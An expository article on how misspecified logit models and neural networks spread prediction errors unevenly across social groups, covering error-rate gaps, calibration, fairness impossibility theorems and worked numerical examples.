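# Neural networks, misspecified logit models and group differences in prediction error

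## The two models and the ways to measure group error

Logit models and neural networks both use recorded facts about a person to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the person takes the bus, repays a loan or develops diabetes. Either model can make more mistakes about one social group than about another. Suppose a transport planner wants to know who uses ride-hailing services such as Uber. The planner has a survey of people's age, income, household and place of residence, fits a model to part of it and predicts ride-hailing use for the rest. Among respondents who took a ride in the past month, the model wrongly labels a much larger share of rural people than of urban people as non-users. If the planner counts predicted users to decide where the service should go, the planner will underestimate rural demand.

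Zheng, Wang and Zhao (2021), in *Equality of opportunity in travel behavior prediction*, found this pattern in a national US travel survey and asked how much of it came from the model. A logit assumes a fixed functional form, which is the shape of the relationship between inputs and outcome, and if that form is wrong, the errors may fall unevenly across groups. A neural network learns the shape from data, so they tested whether it would spread the errors more evenly. In their survey test, the share of missed users was 62 percentage points higher in rural than in urban areas with the logit, and 15 points higher with the network. They attributed the difference largely to the logit's wrong functional form. Whether they are right depends on where the two models differ and on what a gap in missed users measures.

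### The logit and the network

Both models compute a score for each person and pass it through the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For a person with inputs $x = (x_1,\dots,x_d)$:

$$\text{logit: } P(y=1\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_dx_d)}} \qquad\quad \text{network: } P(y=1\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Phi(x)}}$$

In the logit, also called logistic regression, the score is a weighted sum of the inputs. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12. The weight on income is the change in the score for one more unit of income, and it is the same whether a person is rich or poor and lives in a village or a city. Transport researchers interpret the score as the systematic part of the utility that a traveller gets from an option, and a random part represents everything else.

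The network's score $\Phi$ is a composition of layers. Each hidden layer takes many weighted sums of the previous layer's output and applies to each of them a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. The last layer is a plain weighted sum again:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,W_1x+b_1),\quad \dots,\quad h_m=\max(0,\,W_mh_{m-1}+b_m),\quad \Phi(x)=a+w^\top h_m$$

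Zheng and colleagues used three hidden layers of 200 units each. (Their printed formula applies a ReLU to every layer, including the last. This is presumably a notational error, because it would keep the score at or above zero and every probability at or above one half.) The chapter *Multilayer Perceptrons* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* describes the hidden layers as a representation learned from the data and the last layer as a linear predictor on top of it. The network is therefore a logit whose inputs are learned in training rather than taken directly from the survey.

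A ReLU adds a bend to the score. Let $x$ be income in thousands of dollars. The score $-0.02x + 0.04\max(0,\,x-50)$ falls until income reaches 50 and rises from there, which a single weight on income cannot produce. More units add more bends, and enough short straight pieces can closely approximate any smooth curve.

The same device can make the effect of one input depend on another. Let $r$ be 1 for rural residents and 0 for urban ones, and let income $x$ run from 0 to 200. The unit $\max(0,\,x-200r)$ then equals income for urban residents and zero for rural ones, so a weight on that unit is an income slope for urban residents only. A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum (showing this is an exercise in the newer edition of *Multilayer Perceptrons*), so without the bends the network would reduce to the ordinary logit, however many layers it had.

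### Three kinds of misspecification

A model suffers from misspecification when the true relationship lies outside what it can express, whatever values its weights take. The fault may lie in the functional form or in the set of inputs, as d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta (2019), in *Conscientious Classification*, explain to working data scientists. A wrong form can in turn miss a curve or an interaction, so there are three cases to keep apart:

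- A missing curve: ride-hailing use climbs with age until about thirty and then declines, but the model has a single weight on age.
- A missing interaction: higher income goes with many more rides in cities and hardly any more in the countryside, but the model has one income slope for everybody.
- An omitted variable: use depends on whether any drivers work in the area, and the survey never asked.

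The second problem remains even when the model includes the group variable, the input that records whether someone is rural or urban, or a woman or a man. In a plain logit, this variable shifts the score of everyone in the group by the same amount, but both groups still have the same slopes.

Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, construct an example with 101 people. All the young men and old women are positive cases, and all the young women and old men are negative ones. The best classifier that uses neither age nor sex predicts "negative" for everyone and makes 50 mistakes. A linear classifier with one indicator for age and one for sex makes 24, but all of them fall on the young women, whom the first classifier classified correctly. Adding an input equal to 1 for people who are both young and female would remove every mistake.

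In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) use the term aggregation bias for what happens when one model serves groups whose inputs relate differently to the outcome. They give a less artificial example from medicine, HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes. HbA1c levels appear to differ in complex ways across ethnic groups and between the sexes, so a single model for predicting diabetes complications may not suit any group well, even if the training data contains equal numbers from each group.

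Travel models show a similar sensitivity. In *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* (2026), a flexible model let the effect of fares vary more across travellers than a matched logit did, and it predicted a larger shift to public transport if fares fell to zero. The comparison does not show which prediction was right.

Omitted variables are a separate problem from wrong functional form, because no functional form can replace a missing input. In a hypothetical example from d'Alessandro and colleagues, a lender's data show women defaulting more often than men, but the difference might vanish or even reverse once the model accounts for income. If income is missing, the group variable acts as a proxy for it, in a neural network as much as in a logit. In the same guide, d'Alessandro and colleagues play down wrong functional form as a concern with neural networks, given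 enough data. That is reasonable for curves and interactions, but it doesn't help with omitted variables.

A logit can also capture curves and interactions if the analyst adds columns to the data, such as the square of income or income multiplied by the rural indicator. It is still a logit because its score is still a weighted sum of columns. In their simulation with a curved relationship, Zheng and colleagues generated the data from a logit with squared terms, so a logit with those columns would have contained the true model. They compared the network with a logit that had only the plain inputs, so the comparison is as much between specifications as between model types.

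The two models still differ in practice. Forty inputs have 40 squares and 780 pairwise products, and the analyst has to decide in advance which of them to include in the logit. Two analysts who both report "a logit" may therefore have included very different terms. A network can learn curves and interactions during training if there are enough data. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2018) lists functional form among the modelling choices that can change the disparities between groups.

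### Measuring errors by group

Both models produce probabilities, so a yes-or-no prediction needs a cut-off, commonly one half. The true risk is the actual probability of the outcome given the inputs. Predicting "yes" whenever the true risk exceeds one half makes the fewest mistakes, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning. If missing a user is worse than raising a false alarm, the best cut-off is lower.

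Take a made-up model that gives people one of only two scores, 0.8 or 0.2, and apply it to 100 people in each group:

| | People with score 0.8 | Users among them | People with score 0.2 | Users among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural | 10 | 8 | 90 | 18 |
| Urban | 50 | 40 | 50 | 10 |

With a cut-off of one half, everyone with a score of 0.8 is a predicted user. The rural group then has 8 true positives (users whom the model predicts as users), 2 false positives, 18 false negatives and 72 true negatives. The urban group has 40, 10, 10 and 40. The usual measures follow by division:

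| Measure | Definition | Rural | Urban | Rural minus urban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct predictions ÷ everyone | 80/100 = 0.80 | 80/100 = 0.80 | 0 |
| False negative rate (FNR) | missed users ÷ all actual users | 18/26 = 0.69 | 10/50 = 0.20 | +0.49 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | false alarms ÷ all actual non-users | 2/74 = 0.03 | 10/50 = 0.20 | −0.17 |
| Mean error | average score − actual share of users | 0.26 − 0.26 = 0 | 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 | 0 |

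The last column holds the FNR gap and the FPR gap. Zheng and colleagues define each as the rate in the disadvantaged group minus the rate in the other group, so a positive FNR gap means the model misses a larger share of actual users in the disadvantaged group. They look at the FNR when the harm comes from overlooking someone who uses a service. They look at the FPR for outcomes such as finding travel a financial burden, since a bank might hold a false "yes" against an applicant.

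Unlike the two rates, mean error has a sign, and a negative value means that the model underestimates the group. In *Error Parity Fairness* (2022), a negative mean error for one class of counties showed that forecasts had relatively underestimated the spread of COVID-19 there. The weakness of mean error is that opposite errors cancel, so a model that is too high for the young and too low for the old can have a mean error of zero.

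Calibration within groups is a stricter test because it applies at every score. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, require that among the members of a group with a score of $p$, a share $p$ have the outcome. The made-up model passes this test in both groups. Among rural residents, 8 of the 10 with a score of 0.8 are users, as are 18 of the 90 with a score of 0.2. Among urban residents, the figures are 40 of 50 and 10 of 50, respectively.

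This model's probabilities are right and its accuracy is the same in both groups, but it misses 69 per cent of rural users and 20 per cent of urban ones. How much that matters depends on how the planner uses the output. The rural group has 26 users. A planner who counts predicted users gets 10, while one who adds up the probabilities gets exactly 26.

If 27 of the 90 low-scoring rural residents are users instead of 18, and the scores stay the same, calibration fails because a score of 0.2 now goes with a 0.3 share of users. The rural mean error becomes −0.09 and rural accuracy drops to 0.71, but the FNR gap only rises from 0.49 to 0.57. Most of the gap was already there when the probabilities were right, and someone who saw only the 0.57 could not tell how much of it came from miscalibration.

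### Equality of opportunity, and why the measures disagree

The FNR gap owes much of its standing to Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Write $\hat y$ for the prediction, $y$ for the outcome and $z$ for the group. Their criterion of equal opportunity is

$$P(\hat y=1\mid z=0,\,y=1)=P(\hat y=1\mid z=1,\,y=1)$$

Each side is a true positive rate, the share of actual positives that the model correctly predicts. Since the true positive rate is one minus the FNR, the criterion holds exactly when the FNR gap is zero. In the made-up example the rates are 0.31 and 0.80, so the criterion is far from met. The name comes from cases in which $y=1$ is the favourable outcome, such as repaying a loan. The idea is that people who would repay should have the same chance of getting the loan, whichever group they belong to. If a lender codes default as the positive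 outcome, the two error rates swap roles. Hardt and colleagues also define a stricter condition, equalized odds, which adds the requirement of equal FPRs.

A model can have no FNR gap and still predict badly. If it predicts "non-user" for everyone, its FNR is 1 in both groups, so it satisfies the criterion. A more important limitation for comparing a logit with a network is that the criterion is "oblivious", as Hardt and colleagues call it. It depends only on the joint distribution of predictions, outcomes and group membership, not on the inputs or the functional form. An FNR gap alone therefore cannot establish that a model is misspecified. That requires a comparison with the true risk, or at least with a better model.

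The measures can lead to different conclusions about the same model because they average over different people. Accuracy covers everyone, the FNR covers only actual users, the FPR covers only actual non-users, and calibration is measured among people with the same score. In the made-up example, the FNR is worse for rural residents and the FPR is worse for urban ones. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) reports the same pattern in experiments where one group had more fraud than the other, so which group looked disadvantaged depended on the metric. The credit classifier in *Fairness Definitions Explained* (2018) passed the tests of equal FNRs and equal overall accuracy but failed the test of equal FPRs.

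The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants in the United States on their risk of reoffending. Its critics found that Black defendants were more often wrongly labeled high risk, and white defendants more often wrongly labeled low risk. Later analyses found the scores equally well calibrated for both groups. These findings are compatible. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if a score is calibrated within each group, its average among people who have the outcome and its average among people who don't cannot both be equal across the two groups, unless the outcome is equally common in both or prediction is perfect.

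## Why even a correct model can have unequal error rates

Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem covers every calibrated score, including the best one that could be built from the data. A correct model may therefore still have an FNR gap. Before attributing such a gap to a logit's functional form, or crediting a network with closing it, one needs to know the inherent gap, which is the gap that would remain if every prediction equalled the true risk.

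### A correct model with a gap of 28 points

In this example, groups A and B each have 100 people. Everyone has a true risk of either 0.7 or 0.3, which can be determined from the inputs. In group A, 60 people have the higher risk, and in group B, 30 do. The model outputs exactly these risks. With a cut-off of 0.5, it predicts "yes" for everyone at 0.7 and "no" for everyone at 0.3.

| | Group A | Group B |
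|---|---|---|
| People with risk 0.7, predicted "yes" | 60 | 30 |
| True positives among them | 0.7 × 60 = 42 | 0.7 × 30 = 21 |
| False positives among them | 0.3 × 60 = 18 | 0.3 × 30 = 9 |
| People with risk 0.3, predicted "no" | 40 | 70 |
| False negatives among them | 0.3 × 40 = 12 | 0.3 × 70 = 21 |
| True negatives among them | 0.7 × 40 = 28 | 0.7 × 70 = 49 |
| All actual positives | 42 + 12 = 54 | 21 + 21 = 42 |
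| All actual negatives | 18 + 28 = 46 | 9 + 49 = 58 |
| FNR | 12/54 = 22.2% | 21/42 = 50% |
| FPR | 18/46 = 39.1% | 9/58 = 15.5% |
| Accuracy | (42 + 28)/100 = 70% | (21 + 49)/100 = 70% |

If B is the disadvantaged group, the FNR gap is +27.8 percentage points and the FPR gap is −23.6. The model has no misspecification and no estimation error, and it treats any two people with the same risk alike. It misses half of B's positives because half of them come from low-risk people: 70 people at 0.3 produce 21 positives, as many as 30 people at 0.7. In A the high-risk people produce 42 of the 54. (A logit that lacks the right terms can give quite different figures for the same people, as the next section shows.)

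### Infra-marginality

The same calculation works for any spread of risks. Let $r$ be the true risk of a randomly chosen member of the group and $t$ the cut-off. Write $E$ for the average over the group, and $\mathbf 1(\cdot)$ for a quantity that is 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. For a correct model,

$$\text{FNR}=\frac{E[\,r\,\mathbf 1(r\le t)\,]}{E[\,r\,]},\qquad \text{FPR}=\frac{E[\,(1-r)\,\mathbf 1(r>t)\,]}{E[\,1-r\,]}$$

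For group A, the FNR is (0.4 × 0.3) / 0.54 = 0.12 / 0.54, or about 0.22. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that once someone has chosen the inputs, the outcome and the cut-off, the distribution of risk determines nearly every group measure in common use. The model's designer has little room to change that distribution.

Economists and statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. Only the marginal cases, the people whose risk lies right at the cut-off, show what standard a decision-maker applies, but error rates also count everyone further away. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016), which credits Ayres with the first detailed discussion in 2002, illustrates the problem with police searches. Suppose white drivers have either a 1 or a 75 per cent chance of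 carrying contraband, and Black drivers either a 1 or a 50 per cent chance. If officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10 per cent, their searches succeed 75 per cent of the time for white drivers and 50 per cent for Black drivers, although they hold everyone to the same standard.

Another of their examples shows a more troubling problem with inferring search thresholds from group statistics. Police search 71 per cent of "red" drivers and 64 per cent of "blue" ones, and find contraband in 39 and 44 per cent of those searches. These figures fit if police search red drivers with more than a 30 per cent chance of carrying contraband and blue drivers with more than a 35 per cent chance. They fit equally well if the thresholds are 30 per cent for red drivers and 25 per cent for blue drivers, which is stricter on the blue drivers. The two cases have different distributions of risk but the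 same group statistics, so we cannot tell from those statistics which case is real.

The later, longer version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), adds a medical example with real data, in which they estimated diabetes risk from age, body mass index and race for about 15,000 US adults. Some 11 per cent of the Asian Americans and 9 per cent of the white Americans had diabetes. A doctor who orders a blood test for everyone with a risk of at least 1.5 per cent would test 79 per cent of the Asian Americans without diabetes and 67 per cent of the white Americans without it. A modest difference in how common the disease is thus produces a 12-point difference in FPR. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that the best decision rule has unequal FPRs for almost every set of continuous risk distributions. Exceptions exist, but a slight change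 in the distributions makes the FPRs unequal.

Groups usually differ in their base rate, the share of members who have the outcome, but error rates can differ even when base rates do not. Suppose half of group C has a risk of 0.7 and half 0.3, while half of group D has a risk of 0.9 and half 0.1. The base rate is 50 per cent in both groups, but the FNR is 30 per cent in C and 10 per cent in D because the inputs predict the outcome better in D.

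Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide prediction error into unavoidable noise and two avoidable parts, bias and variance. Bias comes from a model too rigid to fit the group, and variance comes from the chance selection of the training sample. The paper proves that if noise differs between groups, no model can bring the expected error gap to zero without additional information or extra bias or variance.

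"Unavoidable" here means unavoidable with the given inputs. If a new survey question revealed the outcome for everyone in group A but nothing about anyone in B, A's FNR would fall to zero while B's stayed at 50 per cent. The inherent gap would widen from 27.8 to 50 points, although nobody's prediction would have got worse. The same benchmark therefore applies to a logit and a network only if they use the same inputs.

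### The impossibility results

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an identity for yes-or-no predictions that shows why the gap in the example cannot close by itself. Let $p$ be the base rate, and let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of predicted positives who actually have the outcome. True positives make up a share $p(1-\text{FNR})$ of the group, and for each of them there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ false positives. Dividing by the share of actual negatives gives

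$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

In the two-risk example, PPV is 0.7 in both groups. The FPR is (0.54/0.46) × (0.3/0.7) × 0.778 = 0.391 for A and (0.42/0.58) × (0.3/0.7) × 0.5 = 0.155 for B. Two groups with the same PPV and different base rates cannot have both the same FNR and the same FPR, except in extreme cases such as a model with no false positives. In the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. COMPAS had roughly equal PPVs for the two groups at the usual cut-offs, so its error rates had to differ.

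Kleinberg and colleagues' result needs no cut-off, because it concerns average scores. A short version of the proof appears in Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*. Let $m_1$ be the average score among people who have the outcome and $m_0$ the average among people who do not. Calibration within groups makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so $p = p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0$. Now suppose $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the same in both groups, and subtract one group's equation from the other's:

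$$p_A-p_B=(p_A-p_B)(m_1-m_0)$$

If the base rates differ, $m_1-m_0$ must be 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so everyone with the outcome then has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0, which is perfect prediction. In the two-risk example, $m_1$ is 0.61 in A and 0.50 in B, and $m_0$ is 0.46 in A and 0.36 in B.

The other exception is equal base rates. When base rates are equal, a score can meet all the conditions, for instance by being the same uninformative value for everyone, but the true risk may not meet them, as groups C and D show.

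Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, derived a minimum size for the conflict, measured by the "separation gap". This is the average distance between a group's mean score and the whole population's mean score, among people with the same outcome. For the true risk, the gap is at least $C\cdot Q$, where $Q$ is the average distance of the groups' base rates from the overall rate and $C$ is the share of the variance in outcomes that the inputs and group membership leave unexplained. In the two-risk example, $Q$ is 0.06 and $C$ is 0.21/0.2496, or 0.84, so the minimum is 0.050, which is also the actual gap. For any other model, the guaranteed minimum is $C\cdot Q$ less a term that shrinks as the model's loss approaches the lowest possible. Better prediction therefore does not eliminate the gap. When Liu and colleagues trained logistic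 regressions on growing samples of census data to predict high incomes, the separation gap did not fall as the loss fell.

*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, 2023) shows that, despite these theorems, many models come close to equal FNRs, FPRs and PPVs at once, even when base rates differ moderately. A calibrated score can also have exactly equal error rates at a particular cut-off, because its PPVs may differ between the two groups. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Vijaykumar, 2020) gives the conditions for this and produces such scores from the COMPAS data.

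In the two-risk example, making the error rates equal lowers accuracy. Suppose we randomly move 15 of A's 60 high-risk people to the lower score and 11 of B's 70 low-risk people to the higher one, then reset each score to the share of positives among the people who now have it. A's scores become 0.70 and 0.41, and B's become 0.59 and 0.30. The scores are calibrated, and both groups have an FNR of about 42 per cent and an FPR of about 29 per cent. But accuracy falls from 70 to about 65 per cent, and 26 people get predictions that contradict the risk implied by their inputs. No rule that uses only these inputs and group membership can do better than about 65 per cent while keeping both error rates equal across the groups.

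*Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) uses limits of this kind to separate unfairness inherent in the data from unfairness caused by choices in building the model. In the paper's experiments, the inherent unfairness grew when patterns of missing values differed across groups.

Suppose a disease produces the same symptoms in two groups but is more common in one. A model that uses only the symptoms then has the same FNR and FPR in both groups, however good or bad it is, as Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. But its scores are too low for the group with more disease. Adding the group variable lets the model correct them, and the error rates then generally differ.

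### What the gap means

Corbett-Davies and Goel think an inherent gap in error rates reflects the groups' risks rather than a fault in the model. In Broward County, police rearrested 21 per cent of Black defendants and 12 per cent of white defendants for violent offences, so any accurate score will distribute the two groups differently around a cut-off. In their view, correctly capturing such patterns does not make a model or its data unfair.

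They also show that making predictions worse can equalise error rates. Starting from their own risk estimates, they progressively discarded information about Black defendants until the FPRs matched. This lowered the probability that a random Black reoffender scored higher than a random Black non-reoffender from 0.76 to 0.57, when guessing would give 0.5. A lower FPR also doesn't mean that a group is better off. If prosecutors began charging many Black people with minor drug offences and judges released them as low-risk, the FPR for Black defendants would fall because the new defendants would enlarge the denominator.

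Chouldechova shows that if a high-risk label brings a longer sentence, then among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between two groups is the difference in their FPRs times the extra length. In the two-risk example, suppose a predicted "yes" brings a sentence of 12 months and a predicted "no" brings 2. People in A who would not reoffend then serve 2.4 months more on average than such people in B, even though the model is correct. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar point about unequal average scores, writing that the innocent members of the higher-scoring group "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores".

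Differences in risk between groups may be real but have unjust causes. For example, Pfohl and colleagues note that racial and ethnic groups have unequal exposure to the social conditions that cause disease. The recorded outcome may also be a biased measure of the real one. Police often arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences, so a model that predicts arrests perfectly can still overstate how often Black people offend. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept both points, but reply that past discrimination does not make an estimate of present risk inaccurate. They also admit that biased outcome data has no easy remedy.

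Their defence is more convincing for some decisions than for others. In diabetes screening, each patient above the cut-off can expect to benefit from the test, given what the doctor knows, even though some will turn out not to have needed it. A defendant who would not have reoffended gets no comparable benefit from being jailed. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that detention mostly benefits the defendant's own community, since most victims of violence know their attacker. That may justify the policy to the community, but it does not justify it to the person in jail.

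Even when the functional form is correct, whoever chose the inputs may also be responsible for an error gap. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants only by postcode. If Black and white applicants from the same postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-default areas. The resulting error gap is inherent in using postcode alone, and it would change if the bank also used income and credit history.

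### The target for comparing a logit with a network

When the question is only whether a network has removed the effects of misspecification, its gap should be compared with the inherent gap rather than with zero. Suppose that in the two-risk example, where the inherent FNR gap is 27.8 points, a misspecified logit has a gap of 40 points and a network has a gap of 10. The network's gap is three quarters smaller than the logit's, but it is further from the inherent gap, being 17.8 points too low while the logit's is 12.2 points too high. A network that learned the true risks exactly would still have a gap of 27.8 points. A gap of that size would not prove that a model is correct, though, because errors in different parts of a group can offset one another.

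In a simulation, the researcher sets the true risks and can compute the inherent gap. With survey data, nobody knows the true risks, and adjusting for differences between the groups is only a partial substitute. Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population so that its inputs match those of one group, then compare the model's errors in the reweighted population with its errors in that group. If the same inputs carry the same risk in both groups, the difference disappears for a correct model. But it also disappears for an arbitrarily bad model that ignores group membership, so the adjustment cannot separate misspecification from an inherent gap, as Pfohl and colleagues warn. Likewise, without an estimate of the true risks, nobody can tell whether the 15-point rural gap that remained with Zheng and colleagues' network is above the inherent gap, below it or about equal to it.

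## How a wrong functional form creates or hides group errors

A wrong functional form can make a logit's error gap larger or smaller than the inherent gap, and it can leave the mean errors of two groups far apart or exactly equal. Zheng and colleagues conclude from their simulation with a curved relationship that misspecification harms fairness as well as accuracy. In small examples worked by hand, the results are less uniform and depend on the sizes of the groups, the spread of the inputs within them, and whether the model includes the group variable.

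### A straight line through a curve

The first example uses a numerical outcome and an ordinary straight-line regression, because the errors then have exact formulas. Everyone's outcome is $y=x^2$ plus random noise. The larger of two groups makes up four fifths of the population and has a mean $x$ of 0. The smaller group has a mean $x$ of 1. In both groups, $x$ has a variance of 1 and a symmetric distribution around its mean. Two people with the same $x$ have the same expected outcome, whichever group they belong to.

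The average of $x^2$ is the variance plus the squared mean, so the average outcome is 1 in the larger group and 2 in the smaller one. The straight line that best fits the whole population is $\hat y=1.103+0.483x$. Its average prediction is 1.10 in the larger group and 1.59 in the smaller one, so the mean errors are +0.10 and −0.41. These errors cancel exactly when weighted by group size, so an analyst who looks only at the overall mean error will miss them.

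For the general case, let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the population shares of the larger and the smaller group, $D$ the difference between their means of $x$, and $s^2$ the variance of $x$ within each group. If $x$ has a mean of zero in the larger group, the slope of the best line is

$$b=\frac{\text{Cov}(x,x^2)}{\text{Var}(x)}=\frac{p_1D\,(p_0D^2+2s^2)}{s^2+p_0p_1D^2}$$

Between the larger and the smaller group, the average prediction rises by $bD$ and the average outcome by $D^2$. The difference in mean error, smaller group minus larger, is therefore

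$$bD-D^2=\frac{(p_1-p_0)\,D^2s^2}{s^2+p_0p_1D^2}$$

In the example this is −0.6/1.16, or −0.52. (The formula also holds when the larger group's mean is not zero. Moving the origin of $x$ only adds a straight-line term to the outcome, and the line absorbs it.)

Because of the factor $p_1-p_0$, the difference is zero when the groups are equal in size. If the smaller group makes up only 5 per cent of the population, its mean error doubles to −0.82, while the larger group's shrinks to +0.04. The line has the wrong shape in all of these cases. With equal groups, it overestimates people in the middle of the range and underestimates people at both ends, but the errors average out to zero in each group.

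### The group variable as a stand-in for the curve

An analyst who noticed the −0.41 might add a group variable $z$, equal to 1 in the smaller group. The best fit is then

$$\hat y=1+0.4x+0.6z$$

The average prediction is now 1 in the larger group and 1 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 2 in the smaller one, so both mean errors are zero. But the group variable has a coefficient of 0.6, although group has no effect on the outcome. At $x=1$ the true average is 1 in both groups, but the model predicts 1.4 for the larger group and 2.0 for the smaller one.

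The coefficient is $(p_0-p_1)D^2$, so it also vanishes when the groups are equal in size. It arises because the smaller group has more people at high values of $x$, where the curve is steep, so group membership helps predict the curvature that the line misses. If the true relationship were $-x^2$, the coefficient would be −0.6. Neither number is evidence that the groups differ in tastes or behaviour.

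The effect on accuracy is less obvious. If $x$ has a normal distribution in each group, the errors that come from the wrong shape alone, leaving out the noise, are as follows:

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line without the group variable: mean error | +0.10 | −0.41 | 0 |
| Line without the group variable: mean squared error | 2.24 | 4.47 | 2.69 |
| Line with the group variable: mean error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
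| Line with the group variable: mean squared error | 2.16 | 4.56 | 2.64 |

Adding the group variable removes the smaller group's mean error but slightly raises its squared error, so the larger group gets all of the improvement in accuracy. The smaller group's squared error rises because the new variable lowers the common slope from 0.48 to 0.40, while the best straight line for that group alone has a slope of 2.

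### Zero mean error by construction

Correct mean errors in both groups look like good evidence for a model. For a logit with a group variable they are no evidence at all, because the fitting procedure guarantees them. Write $s_i$ for person $i$'s score, which is $\alpha+\beta^\top x_i+\gamma z_i$, and $\hat p_i$ for the predicted probability. Fitting the logit means choosing the weights that maximise the log-likelihood

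$$\sum_i\left[\,y_is_i-\log(1+e^{s_i})\,\right]$$

The derivative of each term with respect to the score is $y_i-\hat p_i$. At the maximum, the derivatives with respect to the intercept $\alpha$ and the group weight $\gamma$ must both be zero:

$$\sum_i(y_i-\hat p_i)=0,\qquad \sum_i z_i\,(y_i-\hat p_i)=0$$

Only people with $z=1$ contribute to the second sum, so their errors add up to zero. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that everyone else's errors also add up to zero. So the mean error in the training data is zero in each group.

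The argument does not depend on the true relationship between inputs and outcome. Wüthrich (2026) makes this explicit in *The Balance Property* for a wider family of models used in insurance pricing, showing that the result depends only on the estimation procedure. If the model includes an indicator for each region or income class, the result holds for every one of those groups.

The guarantee of zero mean error within a group depends on a match between the logistic function and the likelihood. A probit model, which uses the normal distribution's curve instead, generally lacks it. The guarantee also doesn't extend to combinations of groups. A logit with one indicator for sex and one for rural residence has zero mean error among women and among rural residents, but it may still overestimate probabilities for rural women and underestimate them for urban women.

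A penalty on large weights, which analysts often add to prevent overfitting, breaks the guarantee as well. If the fit subtracts $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\gamma^2$ from the log-likelihood, the condition for the group becomes

$$\sum_{i:\,z_i=1}(\hat p_i-y_i)=-\lambda\gamma$$

The model then underestimates a group with a positive weight and overestimates one with a negative weight. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) shows more generally that the size of the gradient of the unpenalised loss at the fitted weights measures how far the errors are from averaging to zero.

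The check can also be uninformative on test data. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022), a guide for actuaries, fits several models to workers' compensation claims that average about 13,000. One is a Poisson regression, which, like the logit, has group errors that average out in the training data, where women and men each contribute exactly zero to the mean error. In the test data they contribute 105 and 20, still under 1 per cent of the average claim. One would expect such small errors, since new people from the same population differ from the training sample only by chance. Checking held-out data can therefore reveal bad luck in sampling but still miss a wrong curve.

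Checking whether the errors rise or fall with $x$ does not help either. Fitting the weight on $x$ makes $\sum_i x_i(y_i-\hat p_i)$ zero, so the errors have no straight-line trend. The actuaries' guide recommends dividing a numerical input such as income into low, middle and high bins and computing the mean error in each. This would reveal the problem in the example with $y=x^2$, because the line with the group variable is too high for members of the smaller group with $x$ between about −1.1 and 1.5, and too low for the rest.

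Networks do not automatically have this guarantee, because analysts commonly stop training before the derivatives reach zero to avoid overfitting. *From Chain-Ladder to Individual Claims Reserving* (2026) notes that such networks are biased even on their own training data. A comparison of group mean errors could therefore make a logit with the wrong curve look better than a network that has nearly learned the right one.

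### A hidden gap and an inflated one

Error rates behave differently from mean errors because they depend on which side of the cut-off each score falls. In the two-risk population, 60 of the 100 people in A and 30 of the 100 in B have a risk of 0.7, and the rest have a risk of 0.3. The correct model has an FNR gap of 27.8 points in this population, and a wrong functional form can change that gap.

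Now suppose that risk is high when a single input $x$ is far from zero in either direction. Everyone with $x=-2$ or $x=2$ has a risk of 0.7, and everyone with $x=-1$ or $x=1$ has a risk of 0.3. Within each group, negative values are as common as positive ones. According to the actuaries' guide, the risk of a car accident by age has roughly this shape, since it is high for young drivers, falls, and later rises again.

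In a logit on $x$, the best slope is zero because the outcome is as common at $x = -2$ as at $x = 2$. The model therefore gives everyone the overall rate of 96/200, or 0.48, which is below the cut-off of 0.5, so it predicts "no" for all 200 people. Adding the group variable gives each group its own rate, 0.54 in A and 0.42 in B, and the model then predicts "yes" for all of A and "no" for all of B. A logit with an $x^2$ term recovers the true risks.

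| | Logit on $x$ | Logit on $x$ and group | Logit on $x^2$ (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores in A | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.7 or 0.3 |
| Scores in B | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.7 or 0.3 |
| Mean error in A | −0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean error in B | +0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| FNR in A | 100% | 0% | 22.2% |
| FNR in B | 100% | 100% | 50% |
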